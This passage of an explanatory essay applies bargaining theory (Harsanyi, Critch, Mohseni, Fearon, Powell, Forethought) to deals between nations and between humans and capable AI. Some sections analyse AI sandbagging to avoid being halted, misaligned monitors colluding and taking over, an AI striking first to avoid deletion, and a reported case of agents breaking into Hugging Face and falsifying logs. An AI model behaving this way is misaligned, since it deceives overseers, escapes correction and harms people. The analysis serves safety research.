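Harsanyi had already proposed a more general solution in 1963 that covers any number of parties and accounts for their threats. In his solution, every possible group gives its members a dividend, and a party's payoff is the sum of its dividends from all the groups it belongs to. Members of a group get equal dividends once their utilities are weighted to a common scale.

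When the total is 120 units, A and B have 90 as a pair, so each gets a dividend of 45. A and C get 40 each from their pair, and B and C get 35 each from theirs. These dividends add up to 240 units, but only 120 exist, so the full group's dividend has to be −40 for each member. A ends up with 45 units (45 + 40 − 40), B with 40 and C with 35. These are the Shapley values, which Harsanyi's solution always gives when the parties can pay each other and no group can harm outsiders. With two parties, Harsanyi's solution gives Nash's solution with threats.

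In the full version, every group also chooses what it would do in a fight against everyone outside it, aiming to finish as far ahead of them as possible. Suppose A and B could spend 10 of their 90 units on an attack that destroyed 60 units C already owned. In a fight, they would then be 140 units ahead of C instead of 90. Harsanyi's solution now gives A 53.3 units, B 48.3 and C 18.3, so C's share falls by almost half even though the attack never happens.

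The solution's great advantage is that it handles threats, groups of any size and parties that can't simply pay each other. But it doesn't ensure that the parties will keep to the deal. Without the attack, the deal gives A and B only 85 units between them, and they could get 90 by leaving. With the attack, it gives A and C only 71.7, and they could get 80 by leaving. The solution can also allow more than one division when there are more than two parties, so two analysts could apply it correctly and make different predictions.

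### One AI system with several owners

Members of a coalition might prefer to build one AI system together to act for all of them, rather than divide resources. This would spare them a race between separate systems. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers what such a system should do when its owners have different beliefs as well as different goals.

One simple method is to give each owner a fixed weight and have the system maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. Critch shows that this can leave both owners worse off than they need be. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's camera and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot gives the whole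 cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 90% of 30, or 27, rather than the 20 they would get from an even split. A robot that uses fixed weights can't give both of them an expected 27.

Alice and Bob gamble because each expects to win. Both have diminishing returns to cake, so they would never gamble if they agreed about what the camera would show. If each were only 60% sure of winning, the gamble would be worth 18 to each of them, and both would rather split the cake.

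Critch's main result describes every efficient policy, meaning every plan for the system that no other plan would improve for both owners. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, with each owner's expectation calculated from that owner's own beliefs. In that calculation, each possible observation counts in proportion to the probability that the owner gave it. After the system observes o, it should therefore choose the action that maximises

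w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂],

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the owners gave to o, and E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂] are the utilities that they would now expect from the action. Each owner's weight has been multiplied by the probability that the owner gave to what happened. Control shifts towards whoever predicted it better.

Suppose the United States and China jointly own an AI system and start with equal weights. The system is about to test a new fusion reactor. The United States thinks the test has an 80% chance of succeeding, and China thinks it has a 20% chance. If it succeeds, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, for the United States and 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, for China. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.8 and 0.2. If the test fails, the United States ends up with 0.2 and China with 0.8. The method also works for larger coalitions.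 If a third country starts with the same weight as the other two and thinks the chance is 50%, a success leaves the United States with about 0.53, the third country with 0.33, and China with 0.13.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it changes whose goals the system serves. A good forecast about a reactor makes a country's values count for more, although no one has to think it makes those values better. Critch compares the policy to a device for settling bets, in which each owner accepts less influence if its forecasts prove wrong in exchange for more if they prove right. If the owners have the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, so the weights never change.

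### Whether the members would accept this in advance

Before the test, the United States and China each expect their own weight to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. How much they would gain depends on their utility functions, because a weight of 0.8 isn't the same as 80% of the resources. The next table is for a system that will use a fixed stock of resources partly for American goals and partly for Chinese ones.

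| Utility of resources, for both | US share if the test succeeds | What the policy is worth to each beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 80% | A guaranteed 61% |
| Square root | 94% | A guaranteed 68% |
| Linear | 100% | A guaranteed 80% |

Each owner would prefer this policy to a guaranteed half, even with logarithmic utility. Critch concludes that unless the owners accept some such shift, they will pass up an improvement both want.

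But the two countries can't both be right about the test's chance of success. If that chance is even, a country with logarithmic utility would value the policy only as much as a guaranteed 40%, when it could have had a guaranteed half. The United States should prefer the shifting weights only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 66%. A government that suspects its forecasters are overconfident might sensibly ask for fixed weights.

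Critch makes the strong assumption that each owner knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. If China had run reactor tests that the United States hadn't seen, China's pessimism would give the United States reason to lower its own estimate. Critch suggests that an owner might then give up some of its weight in exchange for the information, but he doesn't work out how this trade would work.

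Owners may also have reason to lie about their beliefs. If the United States has logarithmic utility and China reports honestly, the United States does best to claim that it thinks the chance of success is only 60%. It then gets 75% of the resources after a success and a third after a failure. It values this as much as a guaranteed 64%, compared with 61% if it tells the truth. The policy works like a bet, and the United States gets better odds by seeming less confident than it is. China still prefers the policy to an even split, but the policy's value to China falls from the equivalent of a guaranteed 61% to 55%.

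The theorem does not determine the starting weights. A system that served one owner and ignored the other would count as efficient, so the owners still have to bargain over the weights, and their fallbacks matter as much as in any other deal. Critch notes that an owner might exaggerate its fallback to get a higher weight.

Over time, the shifts can make equal starting weights almost irrelevant. Suppose the two countries disagree in the same way about ten separate tests, and the United States turns out to be right about eight of them. The weights are then 4,096 to 1 in its favor, and with logarithmic utility China gets about 0.02% of the resources. China could have rationally agreed to this, because it would have put the chance of doing so badly at less than 1 in 10,000. An outside judge who wanted control to stay dispersed would object, because an AI system that began under equal control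 now serves one country almost exclusively.

The members could set a minimum weight for each owner. By Critch's theorem, a minimum that ever took effect would usually make the agreement worse for them, judged by their own beliefs at the start. They might accept this anyway, because a country left with 0.02% of the weight would have little reason to keep the system running and might well try to sabotage it.

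## A bargain between humans and a far more capable AI

In Critch's examples, the AI system works for its owners and has no goals of its own. An AI system that did have its own goals would be another party to the bargain, and if it were far more capable than people, they would need some reason to expect good terms from it. One hope is that AI will continue to depend on human labour, institutions and infrastructure, so that both sides keep gaining from cooperation, a relationship biologists call mutualism. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that this hope fails as AI becomes more capable, unless the AI also cares about people.

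The argument requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, and that these goals can differ from the ones their developers intended. It does not depend on what AI systems experience, if anything.

### Better than no deal, worse than before

Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. People who hope for mutualism expect more than this, namely that humans will be better off than they were before AI. The two benchmarks are the same if the parties can go their separate ways, but they differ if the AI could fight people for land, energy and materials, or outbid them.

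Suppose life before AI was worth 63 points to humanity, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave it with 32. Humans should then accept a deal worth 40. The deal avoids a fight and leaves both sides better off than a breakdown would, but humans are still worse off than if AI had never existed. An analyst who compared only peace with war would miss that loss.

### The model

Mohseni treats all humans as one party and all AI systems as another, and gives them one unit of resources to divide. Humans with a share x get a payoff of

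1 − exp(−s × x),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. This is a bounded utility function, so the payoff never exceeds 1. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, which gives 1 − exp(−1), or 0.632. If AI raises s to 10, humans can reach 0.632 with a tenth of the resources.

The AI turns its own share into whatever it wants at a rate of k per unit, so k measures its capability. Four other quantities describe its position:

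- Its independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. Humans can help only if they get some minimum share, which sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure.
- Its degree of care is the weight, from 0 to 1, that it puts on the human payoff instead of its own output.
- The costs of a breakdown are the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans would lose, and the fraction of its maximum output that the AI would lose.
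- Its bargaining power, p, covers advantages such as patience and speed.

The agreement is the asymmetric Nash solution, with a bargaining weight of p for the AI and 1 − p for humans. Nash's axioms don't strictly justify the rule here, because the AI's productivity jumps when humans reach their minimum share. Mohseni therefore presents it as a modelling choice.

The next table shows the results for an AI with no care and 30% independence. Humans need 5% of the resources to help at all, and s is 10. If bargaining broke down, humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff and the AI would lose nothing.

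| AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 0.39 |

Humans had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would have 0.32 if bargaining broke down. They would accept all four deals, but the last two leave them worse off than before AI. In the last row, the AI gives humans only the 5% share needed to keep them useful. If 1% were enough to keep them useful, the AI would still have to give about 4%, because humans would refuse anything worth less than 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power pushes humans down to their disagreement payoff, or to the payoff from the share that keeps them useful if that is higher.

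### What human cooperation is worth

The table omits the AI's capability, k, because k doesn't directly affect the split for an AI without care. It multiplies both what the AI gets from a deal and what it could produce alone, so the split is the same whether k is 1 or 1,000. Capability matters indirectly, by changing the other quantities. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that more capable AI will be more independent, bargain harder, threaten humans with greater losses and have less to fear from them.

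The less the AI depends on human help, the smaller the share of resources it will give up to get it. In the example, the AI is 30% independent, meaning it could make 30% of its full output with all the resources and no human help. If it gives humans a share x of the resources in return for their help, it makes 1 − x of its full output, so it will never give up more than 70%. Humans need 10% to live as well as they did before AI. Once the AI is more than 90% independent, it won't accept any deal that gives them that much. At 94%, it would give them at most 6%, which is worth 0.45 to them. At 100%, it gives them nothing, because giving up any resources would reduce its output.

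The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni accepts that human work would then be worth something to the AI, but argues that it has to be worth more than the share humans need. Smith acknowledges an exception: if energy can be turned into computing power, it could be profitable to starve people and build more AI. Competition among AI systems for human partners can raise the human share as far as the ceiling, but the ceiling still falls as AI becomes more independent.

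Humans may also have leverage because they can do damage. Suppose they could destroy data centres that produce 20 units of output. A fully independent AI that can make 100 units would give up up to 20% of the resources to prevent this. If it can make 1,000 units, it would give up at most 2%, well short of the 10% that humans need. Mohseni doesn't call it mutualism when peace rests only on such threats, since the AI would do better if there were no humans.

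Any leverage humans have over the AI also belongs to particular people. Like the rival laboratories that needed one owner's chips, identical human groups undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs what they supply. Mohseni computes a case in which 5% of the population controls computing and its supply chain. This elite stays above its pre-AI baseline, without any care from the AI, until the AI is 92% independent. The majority needs the AI's degree of care to be 0.81 to stay above its own baseline when the AI is only 50% independent. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the elite's figures, the majority would also need no care at 50% independence. Still, the example gives a reason to doubt that control of chips protects humanity as a whole, since it may protect only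 the people who have that control and leave everyone else relying on their goodwill.

### How much care is enough

Once the AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear from humans, only care can keep them above their pre-AI baseline. To leave humans the share x that they need, the AI gives up k × x units of its own output, and humans get a payoff b of 0.632 instead of nothing. An AI with degree of care α prefers this to keeping everything only if α × b is greater than (1 − α) × k × x. Its care must therefore exceed

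k × x / (k × x + b).

Larger human shares are no easier to justify, because human utility is concave.

| AI capability, k | Share humans need, x | Lower bound on care |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 |

In the last row, human productivity has grown as fast as AI capability, so humans need only a thousandth of the resources and the bound is the same as in the first row. The bound holds for any bargaining rule. An AI with all the bargaining power needs somewhat more care than the bound, about 0.73 in the first and last rows and 0.996 in the second.

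These figures depend on the units of the human payoff. If it ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, b would be 63.2, and the first two bounds would fall to 0.02 and 0.61. Nash's solution doesn't need a common scale for the two parties' utilities, but a degree of care does, because it adds the human payoff to the AI's output. A figure of 0.99 therefore doesn't show how close to perfect an AI has to be. On any fixed scale, though, the bound approaches 1 as k × x grows.

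Whether the required care approaches 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it places on another unit of resources grows without limit relative to the unit's value to humans at their baseline. This is true of an AI that values the number of paperclips it makes, because better factories get more paperclips from each tonne of steel. But if an AI values the fraction of its potential output it achieves, and humans need a tenth of the resources, the lower bound on its care is only about 0.14, whatever its capability.

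Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, both with and without the assumption that the value of the AI's goals grows with its capability. About 42% of the combinations required care of at least 0.9 with that assumption, and none did without it. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges used, so they aren't probabilities, but the prediction that humans need a nearly perfect AI clearly depends on this assumption.

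### Cheap wants and modest goals

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, is more hopeful because he expects AI systems with unaligned goals to appear before they can take over the world, and he thinks most of them would do better by working and trading than by stealing. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only paperclips would risk deactivation if it committed crimes, but if it could own property, it could buy or make paperclips openly.

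Replying to readers, Barnett also says that once AI no longer needs humans, they would be easier to harm, but there would be less reason to harm them. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, whom hardly anyone has a motive to fight because they almost never get in the way of other people's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have such a motive.

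Economic growth strengthens this case. If the economy became a thousand times larger, a thousandth of it could pay for everything people have now, and giving up that share would barely affect an AI with modest goals. Mohseni agrees that it would take few resources to satisfy people who want only consumption, and that an AI with bounded goals would have little reason to harm them. If the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything that humans have, they would keep their baseline even if bargaining broke down.

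But an AI doesn't have a reason to support humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. If it doesn't care about humans and has endless uses for resources, it loses something on every unit it leaves to them, however rich it is. Mohseni adds that technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need only up to a point. Part of the disagreement is therefore whether human needs will shrink as fast as AI's uses for resources grow, which nobody can yet measure.

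One reader of Barnett's essay objects that a negotiated peace could amount to extortion. AI systems could agree among themselves to demand what humans own and threaten war if humans refused. As the AI systems had less to lose from a war, their offers would get worse, until humans had to choose between a painless death and a painful one. Barnett thinks even extortion wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He expects people could still get something like a comfortable retirement, though he admits he hasn't fully defended this. Bargaining theory doesn't support his comparison with a world without AI, because it guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which is what they would get if no deal were reached.

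A comfortable retirement also leaves out the power to correct the AI, which some people may value for its own sake. Suppose humans put a weight c on control and 1 − c on consumption, and would use full control to correct the AI with probability r. The AI's goals are bounded and already satisfied to a level g, where 1 is the maximum. Mohseni shows that if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans stay above their baseline only if its care is at least

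r × g / (r × g + c).

If c and r are both 0.5 and g is 1, the AI's degree of care must be at least 0.5. This bound doesn't rise with capability, but it applies even when the AI's goals are satiable. Better oversight raises the bound, because an AI loses more by accepting correction when correction is likely to happen. If r rose to 0.9, the bound would rise to 0.64.

The result assumes that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control. It therefore gives no reason for worry to anyone who would happily accept Barnett's retirement and let AI run everything else.

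### Legal rights and repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein look for a way to make peace more advantageous than conflict, even when the AI doesn't care about humans. They start from present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds a system pursuing the wrong goals has strong reason to delete or retrain it, which gives a capable system a reason to strike first.

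Their model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking therefore gains a side 2,000 if the other is peaceful and 1,000 if the other attacks, so both attack.

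A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A promise not to delete AI systems wouldn't be credible either, because keeping it would leave humans worse off. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. Courts could enforce small trades, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than a successful attack. Neither side then wants to attack a peaceful trading partner. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, though, because neither side wants to stay peaceful while the other attacks.

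The calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 5,000. The argument therefore works for any party that discounts gains by less than about 20% a year if trades are daily, or about 0.7% a year if they are monthly.

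How long the trades stay valuable probably matters more. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could have something to offer long after AI surpasses them at every task. An AI that can achieve more with an hour of computing loses more by spending that hour on minor work, so it might gain more by paying people to do it. They think this incentive would disappear only for an AI with almost no limits on its time, computing power and energy, and they accept that cooperation would then be impossible. They also accept that trade could end sooner if keeping people alive used energy that the AI wanted for itself.

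Mohseni replies that the gains from trade go to zero as the AI stops depending on humans. If each trade were worth 0.03 instead of 3, it would take about 167,000 of them to match a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein agree that trade would no longer protect people who had nothing left to offer, but they don't think that outcome is inevitable. They also measure success by whether a catastrophic war is avoided, while Mohseni asks whether humans would be better off than before AI.

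Laws that bound AI after that point would protect people, but someone would have to enforce them. If the enforcer were another AI, humans would instead depend on that AI caring about them. AI enforcement might also break down. Suppose aligned AI variants leave 10% of their resources to humans, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. By Mohseni's result, misaligned variants spread unless they expect to lose more than 10% of their resources to penalties. If monitors catch 80% of them and take 25% of the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 20% and misaligned variants die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population and misaligned ones don't report each other, the expected penalty falls as misaligned variants spread. Once they make up more than half of the population, the expected penalty drops below 10% and they take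 over.

### Why humans might halt a transition that helps both sides

Humans may stop AI from becoming independent even if a good deal would be possible afterward, because an AI that is gaining power can't easily make a credible promise to keep today's terms. A rising state has the same problem when it bargains with a declining one.

Mohseni models this in two periods. In the numerical example, the AI begins with a capability of 2 and 20% independence. If it has no care, the Nash solution gives humans 62% of the resources, worth 0.84 to them, and leaves the AI with 0.76 units of output. Humans can keep that arrangement by halting AI development, or let the AI's capability grow to 100. Both sides would gain from that growth if humans then took a 20% share, because the more productive resources would make that share worth 0.86 to humans and let the AI produce 80 units with the rest.

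But a fully independent AI that doesn't care about humans would have no reason to give them the 20%. Humans would fall to their new disagreement payoff of 0.13. If they foresee this, they halt, and the AI loses a hundredfold increase in output because it can't bind itself to a promise. A device that forced it to keep its promise would solve the problem, if the AI couldn't later find a way around it. The two sides would also have to bargain over the terms, so Mohseni recommends building such devices while humans still have leverage.

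A moderate amount of care can make this problem worse. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power, and found that humans halted a mutually beneficial transition in 65% of cases when the AI had no care, 86% when its care was 0.8, and 43% when it was 0.99. They never halted it when care was 0.998 or more. An AI with a care of 0.8 gives humans everything in the first period, when it can't do much with resources. Humans then have a payoff of 0.95 to protect, and they would need 30% of the resources to match it later.

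Humans also have to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by appearing weak, unless hiding its ability has serious drawbacks or evaluators are likely to notice. This is true even of an AI that cares about people, as long as it wants to keep running, so catching an AI hiding its abilities wouldn't show that it was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

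## Checking that a deal would be reached and kept

A bargaining solution describes the split that two parties would choose if they reached a deal and kept it, so a modeller who has calculated one still has to check both conditions. In Mohseni's model, for example, humans may halt a change that would help both sides because the AI can't commit to sharing the gains later. States can miss good deals for this and other reasons.

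### Why parties fight when a deal exists

Two sides can both gain by settling when a fight would do damage, as with Tomasik's bull seals. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them from settling. He imagines two states dividing $100, where either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. With linear utility, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than that. In general, if the total is 1, A wins with probability p, and war costs A c₁ and B c₂, both prefer any deal that gives A between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

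Fearon considers three reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the dispute may be over something they can't divide.

If both states in his example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 would satisfy them. But two rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds. Strictly rational states can therefore disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength.

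Suppose the United States and China have linear utility and are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy 20. The United States doesn't know whether China's secret AI programme gives it a 20% or a 50% chance of winning. A weak China would accept 16 units, and a strong one would want 40. If the United States offers 40, it keeps 60 for certain. If it offers 16 and thinks there is a 75% chance that China is weak, it gets 73 on average, counting the 40 it would expect from a war with a strong China. The lower offer is better for the United States, even though it carries a 25% risk of war. A strong China would like to reveal its strength, but a weak China would make the same claim. In an AI race, proving an advantage could also reduce it, because a government that demonstrated a new way into its rival's computer networks would show the rival what to repair.

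Fearon finds indivisible goods the least convincing of the three reasons. Parties can usually pay each other, add other issues to the deal or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts. In principle, even the rival candidates for the Spanish throne, whose dispute led to the Franco-Prussian War, could have taken turns. Control of a single AI system could likewise be assigned by lottery.

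Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the real difficulty with indivisible goods is getting the loser to accept the result. If two evenly matched powers want a prize worth 100 units and a war would destroy 20 of them, each prefers a fair lottery, with an expected value of 50, to a war with an expected value of 40. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and could still expect 40 from fighting. A modeller who predicts a lottery therefore has to explain what would stop the loser from fighting.

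### When power is shifting

Powell finds that a large, rapid shift in power is the common cause of several kinds of commitment problem, because it can make a state unwilling to rely on promises. States may attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, or because whoever strikes first has an advantage. They may also fight over things that affect their future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

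For example, suppose the United States and China have linear utility and share resources that will yield 100 units this year and 900 over all later years. A war at any time would destroy 20% of what remained and leave the winner with the rest. China has an even chance of winning today, so war is worth 400 to each power, while an even split is worth 500. But an American AI project will reduce China's chance to 5% by next year. The United States could then expect 684 of the remaining 900 units from a war, so it would leave China at most 216. Even if the United States also gave China all 100 units from this year, China would get at most 316, so it does better to attack now and expect 400.

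If China's chance were going to fall only to 45%, it could count on at least 324 units later, because it could expect that much from fighting then. Together with this year's 100 units, that would give it at least 424, so it would have no reason to attack. The speed of AI progress therefore matters as much as who is ahead. A modeller should calculate what each side would gain by breaking the deal at every later date, not just at the signing.

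The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. That conclusion depends on how quickly AI could change the military balance, which is hard to know in advance.

Better information won't always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims as 1939 went on, and fought because it was unwilling to satisfy them. Similarly, a spy who discovered that a rival's AI project was a year from an overwhelming lead might make war more likely.

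### Incompatible demands between capable agents

AI systems might be able to make binding commitments that governments can't. This would help with the problem Powell describes, but two systems could also commit themselves to a fight, as in the earlier example of the attack on B's power grid. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how such fights can start. It comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI. In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource in two phases, before and after a time T.

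Before T, each agent chooses a program, which is a procedure that determines what the agent will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. The program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. She can choose her program in stages, first committing to one part, such as never accepting less than half, or she can hand the remaining decisions to a successor. She can also open or close the channels through which she learns about Bob's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing better ways to commit.

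T is the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and specify what each agent will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource accordingly. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob for 70%, each follows its program's instructions for failure, which could be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

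Even intelligent agents can end up in such a clash. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and a fight would leave each agent with 20. Two flexible agents would get 50 each. An agent committed to demanding 70 would get it from a flexible one, who would keep 30, but two committed agents would fight. If Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob has committed, committing is worth 55 units to her on average, and staying flexible is worth 44. Bob reasons the same way, so both commit and each gets 20. Committing is worth more on average to any agent who thinks the chance that the other has committed is below two thirds.

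Alice and Bob both underestimated that chance. DiGiovanni's model allows this because it doesn't assume that agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, or that they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is a best response to the other's. Even an equilibrium might not prevent a fight. In the equilibrium where Alice and Bob behave alike, each commits two thirds of the time, so they fight in four cases out of nine.

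Alice could wait to see what Bob does, but if Bob knows that she is watching, he has a reason to commit first. She might avoid learning what Bob does so that an early commitment can't influence her. If Bob did the same, neither would discover in time that their commitments conflict. DiGiovanni also mentions an outer layer of the program that renegotiates when demands conflict. Its terms would need care, because if it gave each agent 50 units after every clash, neither would have anything to lose by demanding 70.

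The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has the kind of private information Fearon describes, so incompatible demands can arise without either of his two main causes of war. It is a framework for thinking about such cases and gives no estimate of how often they would occur. Anyone modelling a bargain between AI systems should still ask whether each could see the other's commitments before making its own.

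### The case for dealing early

Forethought argues that delay usually makes a deal less valuable, even if nobody breaks it. In its US-China race with logarithmic utility, the surplus from a deal when the United States has a probability p of winning is

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

Forethought assumes that the two powers share one estimate of p and revise it rationally. They can't expect it to rise, because if they did, they would already have raised it. Their average forecast of tomorrow's p is therefore today's p, a property that makes p a martingale. The surplus is also concave in p, since its second derivative is

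−16 × (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))),

which is always negative. By Jensen's inequality, any news that might move the odds reduces the surplus on average.

At even odds, the surplus is 98% of the total. If news will move the odds to 90:10 in favour of one power or the other, the surplus will be about 60% either way. The surplus also falls on average when one side is already ahead. If the United States' chance is 80% and news is equally likely to move it to 70% or 90%, the surplus will change from 84% of the total to either 94% or 60%, an average of 77%.

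The surplus falls because each power's share becomes a gamble. No resources are lost, since the two powers still divide all 10,000 units if they make a deal after the news. At odds of 90:10, Nash's solution gives the favourite about 8,850 units and its rival 1,150. Before the news, each power has an even chance of getting either share, and it values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 3,190 units. It could have had 5,000 by dealing at once.

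The power that is ahead may still want to wait. Forethought finds that if the two will always split the surplus evenly, delay helps the leader and hurts its rival. If the United States has an 80% chance, it would get 5,789 units now, but waiting is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,091. China would get 4,211 now, and waiting is worth only 3,759 to it. China can solve the problem by offering the United States 6,150 units immediately and keeping 3,850, which leaves both better off than waiting.

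All of this depends on diminishing returns and shared beliefs. News about the odds gives two powers with linear utility no reason to hurry. And if Washington expects its chip controls to widen its lead while Beijing expects Chinese chips to close the gap, both may prefer to wait.

The assumption that the terms are enforceable is the hardest to defend. If the only alternative were a race, an even split agreed at even odds could survive a shift to 90:10 without enforcement, because the favourite would still prefer the split. At 99:1, racing would be worth 9,120 units to the United States, so it would need some other reason to keep to a split that gave it 5,000.

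Early enforcement would also be less reliable, because nobody would have tested the technology. Suppose a deal made at even odds might collapse immediately into a race, but one made after the news has moved the odds to 90:10 would certainly hold. Both powers should wait if the early deal has less than about an 89% chance of holding. Forethought's argument is a reason to start work on enforcement early, but not to sign a deal before enforcement works.

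### What could hold a deal together

No higher authority can enforce agreements between the United States and China. Reputation and sanctions also stop being effective deterrents if breaking an agreement would let one power take control of nearly everything. Forethought discusses five alternatives.

| Device | What each side must be able to observe | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth with retaliation | The other's resources, weapons and AI capabilities | One side secretly builds something decisive |
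| Staged renegotiation | How the other uses the resources covered by each stage | Both race to be stronger when the stage ends |
| Self-binding AI systems | What the other's system would really do | A system has a hidden exception or retaliates by mistake |
| A jointly built enforcer | The enforcer's goals and any tampering with them | One side captures or overpowers it |
| Merged institutions | Whether the other keeps a separate capability in reserve | One side leaves once it can manage alone |

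Under balanced growth, the two powers expand together, and each punishes small violations by the other. This works only if no single violation could be decisive and both sides are patient. Suppose cooperation is worth 5 units a year to each power, and a power could seize 30 units at once by cheating but would lose all later cooperation. If it values each year 10% less than the one before, the lost cooperation is worth 45 units to it, so it cooperates. With a 20% discount, the loss is only 20 units, so it cheats.

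The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited missile defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Kokotajlo's proposal to build data centres where a rival could destroy them would create a similar vulnerability. But either a large data centre or a better algorithm could shift the balance of power, and the algorithm is harder to detect by satellite.

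Keeping the balance could also be expensive. Powell shows that states may prefer war if deterring each other indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If two evenly matched powers own 50 units each and each must spend 15 on deterrence, peace is worth 35 to each. A war that destroyed 20 units and eliminated the loser would give each power a half chance of owning the remaining 80, worth 40 on average.

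With staged renegotiation, each side commits to less at the start. The first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. Forethought compares this to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. But the next stage will reflect the balance of power at that time. If the odds have moved to 90:10, the weaker side has lost the insurance it wanted. Both sides also have a reason to race for power before the deadline.

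A government could instead put an AI system in charge of retaliation, or of damaging the government's own assets if the government broke the deal. Forethought compares such systems to Dead Hand, the Soviet mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but thinks they could respond proportionately to small violations. The rival would have to inspect the system and be sure that its owner couldn't override it. Two governments that installed such systems without coordinating might also, like Alice and Bob, make commitments that lead directly to a fight.

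A jointly built enforcer might be an AI-controlled military strong enough to punish either power. If humans commanded such a force, there would be an enormous incentive to capture or influence it. Forethought hopes that joint design could make an AI's motives easier to verify and harder to tamper with, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Developers would struggle to convince a foreign government that an AI army was safe if they couldn't contain their own agents during a test.

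Merging would make the powers depend on each other, so that either would lose by leaving. Members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policies and competition rules, and many adopted a shared currency, partly to make conflict less likely. Forethought also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI together. Joint development would let each side see much of what the other was doing, but it would have to begin before either side could win alone. Even a deeply integrated member can leave, as Britain left the European Union.

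Forethought is fairly unsure whether any such deal would work, but is more hopeful than not, and notes that the parties could combine several methods. Combining them would help most if they failed for different reasons. For example, satellites that count data centres could support a treaty even if inspectors couldn't read an AI system's goals, but a self-binding system and an AI army would both be useless in that case.

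### Binding people before they understand

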